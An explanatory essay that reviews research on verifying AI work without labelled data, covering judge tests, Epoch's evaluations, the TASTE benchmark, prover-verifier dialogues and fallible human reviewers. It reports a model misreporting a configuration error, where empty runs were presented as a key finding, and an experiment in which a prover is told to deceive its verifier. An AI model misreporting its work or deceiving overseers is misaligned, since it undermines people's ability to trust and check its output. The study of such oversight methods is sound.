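De Wynter (2025), in *Labelling Data with Unknown References*, tries to establish whether a judge is trustworthy when no labelled examples are available. The method, the No-Data Algorithm, borrows the challenges of interactive proofs. It assumes that the correct label depends only on a known rubric of yes-or-no criteria and a rule for combining the answers into a label. The judge claims to know that rule.

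In the experiments, the items were strings of zeros and ones. One criterion was whether the string has an even number of ones, another was whether it has more than five, and a third combined two conditions. The correct label was the majority of the three answers. For each string, the test ran three rounds as follows:

1. The judge produces a similar string, along with a proposed label.
2. A verifier program picks one of two challenges at random. One requires the two strings to give the same answers on the rubric. The other compares parts of the strings on every criterion, including the separate conditions inside a combined one.
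3. If the judge's string fails the challenge, the judge fails the test for that item.

De Wynter argues that a judge that lacks the knowledge to label the data passes r rounds with probability (1/4)^r, or 1.6 percent for three rounds. That seems too low, because a judge that can always meet one of the two challenges should pass each round half the time, which gives 12.5 percent for three rounds. In one test, a judge that acted as if it had the combining rule, but didn't, passed on 15 to 17 percent of familiar items.

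The main results compare a decision tree, which is a simple machine learning model, with the language model o3-mini. Both had seen labelled examples of one rubric but not of the other:

| Judge | Rubric | Items on which it passed | Accuracy of its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Familiar | 100.0% | 62.2% |
| Decision tree | Unfamiliar | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| o3-mini | Familiar | 81.3% | 99.8% |
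| o3-mini | Unfamiliar | 28.0% | 60.6% |

The test clearly separated familiar from unfamiliar data. But the decision tree passed every challenge on the familiar rubric while mislabelling 38 percent of the items, and o3-mini passed less often although its labels were almost perfect. Neither challenge uses the label, so a judge that can produce matching strings could mislabel all of them and still pass. De Wynter accepts that a judge with many passes and low accuracy is probably honest but wrong.

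The algorithm can therefore detect a judge that doesn't understand the rubric, but it can't limit the judge's error rate. It also needs a rubric that a program can apply. For the hospital's plan, someone would have to write a program that decides whether the staff training is adequate. Writing such a program for every criterion would mean building most of the missing validator.

### How models do on open-ended work

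Researchers can avoid unreliable AI judges by having people grade the work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, did this with tasks from its own staff, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. The graders wrote rubrics based on the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100 percent means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the rubric items on average. They count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work. The items a model meets may also be the easy ones. For example, models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

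Open-ended engineering work is hard to check. In a pilot experiment on other models, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A validator could confirm that the 22 percent was calculated correctly, but a reviewer would have to ask why so many runs returned nothing to catch the error, and a rubric written in advance might not include that question.

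Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the evaluation in November with six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect a contractor to. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Lu and colleagues measured this bias on problems with answer keys, and Hong found it in much stronger models on work without one.

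A model can have a high average rubric score and still fail every task, so the score isn't an error rate. Errors accumulate over rubric items as they do over the steps of a solution, which means a model that meets 95 percent of the items can fail most tasks. The PAC rule would treat each task as one test, and the models passed none by the employee standard.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models' judgment directly by giving them 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' labels on 60 percent of the pairs. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that people would match those labels on 77 percent.

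With only 92 pairs, a judge that guesses at random will score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 of 100 tests. The best model's score was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. Sarah Wang's (2026) rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…*, supports this reading. Newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Skill at mathematics and programming has evidently not given these models the experts' sense of which research is promising.

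How often people agree with the labels matters just as much for certification. If they disagree on nearly one pair in four, "correct" means matching a judgment that another qualified person may well dispute. No number of such labels would support a claim that a model's choices are wrong at most 1 percent of the time.

### Challenging an answer and declining to give one

A more careful procedure should give better results. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with Sudoku. A reviewer can examine a long piece of work in small parts. A system can also decline to answer when it is unsure, so that people need to review only the doubtful cases.

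Sedoc and colleagues combine all three ideas in a dialogue between two models. The prover gives an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover must defend that claim or change its answer. The dialogue lasts at most 12 turns. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

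With GPT-5.4 as the prover and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier, the system reported 43 percent of its answers to the 198 science questions. Of the reported answers, 97.6 percent were right, compared with 63 percent of the withheld ones. The dialogue also caught mistakes that repetition missed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover, the system withheld 8 of the 12 wrong answers that the model had given in all eight tries.

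Zhang and colleagues, a group with the same three members, later counted how many of the provers' initial answers the verifiers accepted unchanged. They included Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, from which both studies used 513 multiple-choice questions:

| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
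| Graduate-level science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |

In the last row, the verifier accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku 4.5 could challenge only the claims it partly understood and accepted the ones it couldn't evaluate at all. The stronger pair did better overall but may have had the same trouble with the 25 engineering questions. The verifier accepted 16 answers, of which 5 were right, and withheld 9, of which 5 were right. The sample is too small to show that accepted answers were less likely to be right than withheld ones, but there is no sign that the verifier's decisions helped.

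Sedoc and colleagues regard this reversal as a warning, available without ground truth, that the verifier can't judge the task reliably. But they could detect the reversal only by comparing the accuracy of accepted and withheld answers, which requires the correct answers, as Zhang and colleagues note. A hospital that used the same procedure on its plan would see the verifier accept the plan but could not tell which row of the table applied.

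In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues gave the prover, Sonnet 4.6, the right answer to each science question and told it to argue for a wrong one. The verifier, Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases. This rose to 18 when the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance. A verifier that rejects more than 90 percent of deliberate falsehoods is useful, but the experiment covers only two ways of deceiving it, whereas an interactive proof limits the success of every possible strategy.

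When work is split into parts, the dialogue also doesn't establish whether the parts add up to a solution. The hospital can check parts of its plan very well using ordinary tests with good validators. For example, it can rehearse the move on a copy of the data, confirm that every record arrives unchanged and measure how long the transfer takes. But the plan can pass all these tests and still fail because nobody thought about the ambulance service, which reads the old records through a separate connection. PAC-reasoning leaves the question of whether the parts are enough to a decomposition oracle, and for a plan like this the only available oracle is someone's judgment.

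### Human reviewers who make mistakes

Interactive proofs normally assume that the verifier never makes an error in carrying out a check. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption, because the verifier they have in mind is a person. Suppose a check, if carried out correctly, passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the reviewer carries it out correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every botched check passes. The probability that a false claim passes one check is then at most

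1 − c(1 − q),

and the probability that it passes n such checks is at most this number to the power n. The reviewer accepts once the result falls to δ or below, and rejects the claim if any check fails. The limit holds however the AI system adapts its answers, provided that q and c are valid after every possible course of the dialogue.

Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks them at random. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1 percent chance of picking it, so q is 0.99. With c = 0.9, a bad schedule passes each check with probability at most 0.991, and the organiser needs 332 passed checks to reach δ = 0.05. They conclude that this far exceeds a realistic limit of 20 checks.

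As with the legal contract, random checking is a poor choice here because it suits widespread errors rather than a single fatal omission in an otherwise sound plan. If the organiser instead checked all 100 requirements once, they would miss the conflict only if they got that one check wrong, which has a probability of at most 10 percent. A second reviewer whose mistakes are independent would reduce this to at most 1 percent and bring the total to 200 checks.

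Longer reviews also make the reviewer more likely to reject good work, because every check is another chance to make a mistake. The theorem's guarantee that the organiser will accept a correct schedule holds only if every check is done correctly. If each check is 90 percent reliable, the probability that all 332 are correct is practically zero, so the guarantee almost never applies, though many of the mistakes would be harmless in practice.

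Several small checks can still be better than one big one. In another example, a person checks a matrix product either by recomputing it or by running five rounds of Freivalds' check. Recomputing is exact in principle, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the person does it without error only 93.8 percent of the time, so the limit on false acceptance is 6.2 percent. Each round of Freivalds' check is much easier, and five rounds lower the limit to 3.3 percent. This result depends on assumptions about how difficult each task is for a person. If recomputing were half as demanding, it would also meet the 5 percent target.

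Zhang and colleagues did not test human reviewers, and the earlier experiments they cite had mixed results. AI-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Explanations from a language model made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing. In an experiment where each judge saw only one step of an argument, the judges caught some faulty arguments, but their combined verdicts were unreliable. This last result is the most worrying for engineering, because reviewers of a large design usually see only the part in their own speciality.

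The theory also doesn't cover the kind of work for which it is most needed. It applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, so Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, contested judgments and questions about what people prefer. For example, it covers the claim that a schedule has no conflicts but not the claim that the schedule is good.

### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, better models alone won't close the gap. A validator lets developers train a model on its successes and the model retry until it succeeds, and neither is possible when nobody can easily say what counts as success. The hope that checking is easier than producing would then hold mainly for tasks that are already easy to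 check.

There is strong evidence that models do better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgment. Hong and colleagues found this gap, and models that can solve famous mathematical problems did barely better than chance on *TASTE*.

It is less certain whether the gap is growing. Claude Fable's average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65 to 82 percent between the October and November rounds, if the two rounds are comparable, while GPT-6's stayed at 65. Epoch also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Its staff could make that decision because they had made many such charts and could recognise a good one at a glance. The hospital, by contrast, has never moved its records, and it may not discover any flaws in the plan until the night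 of the move.
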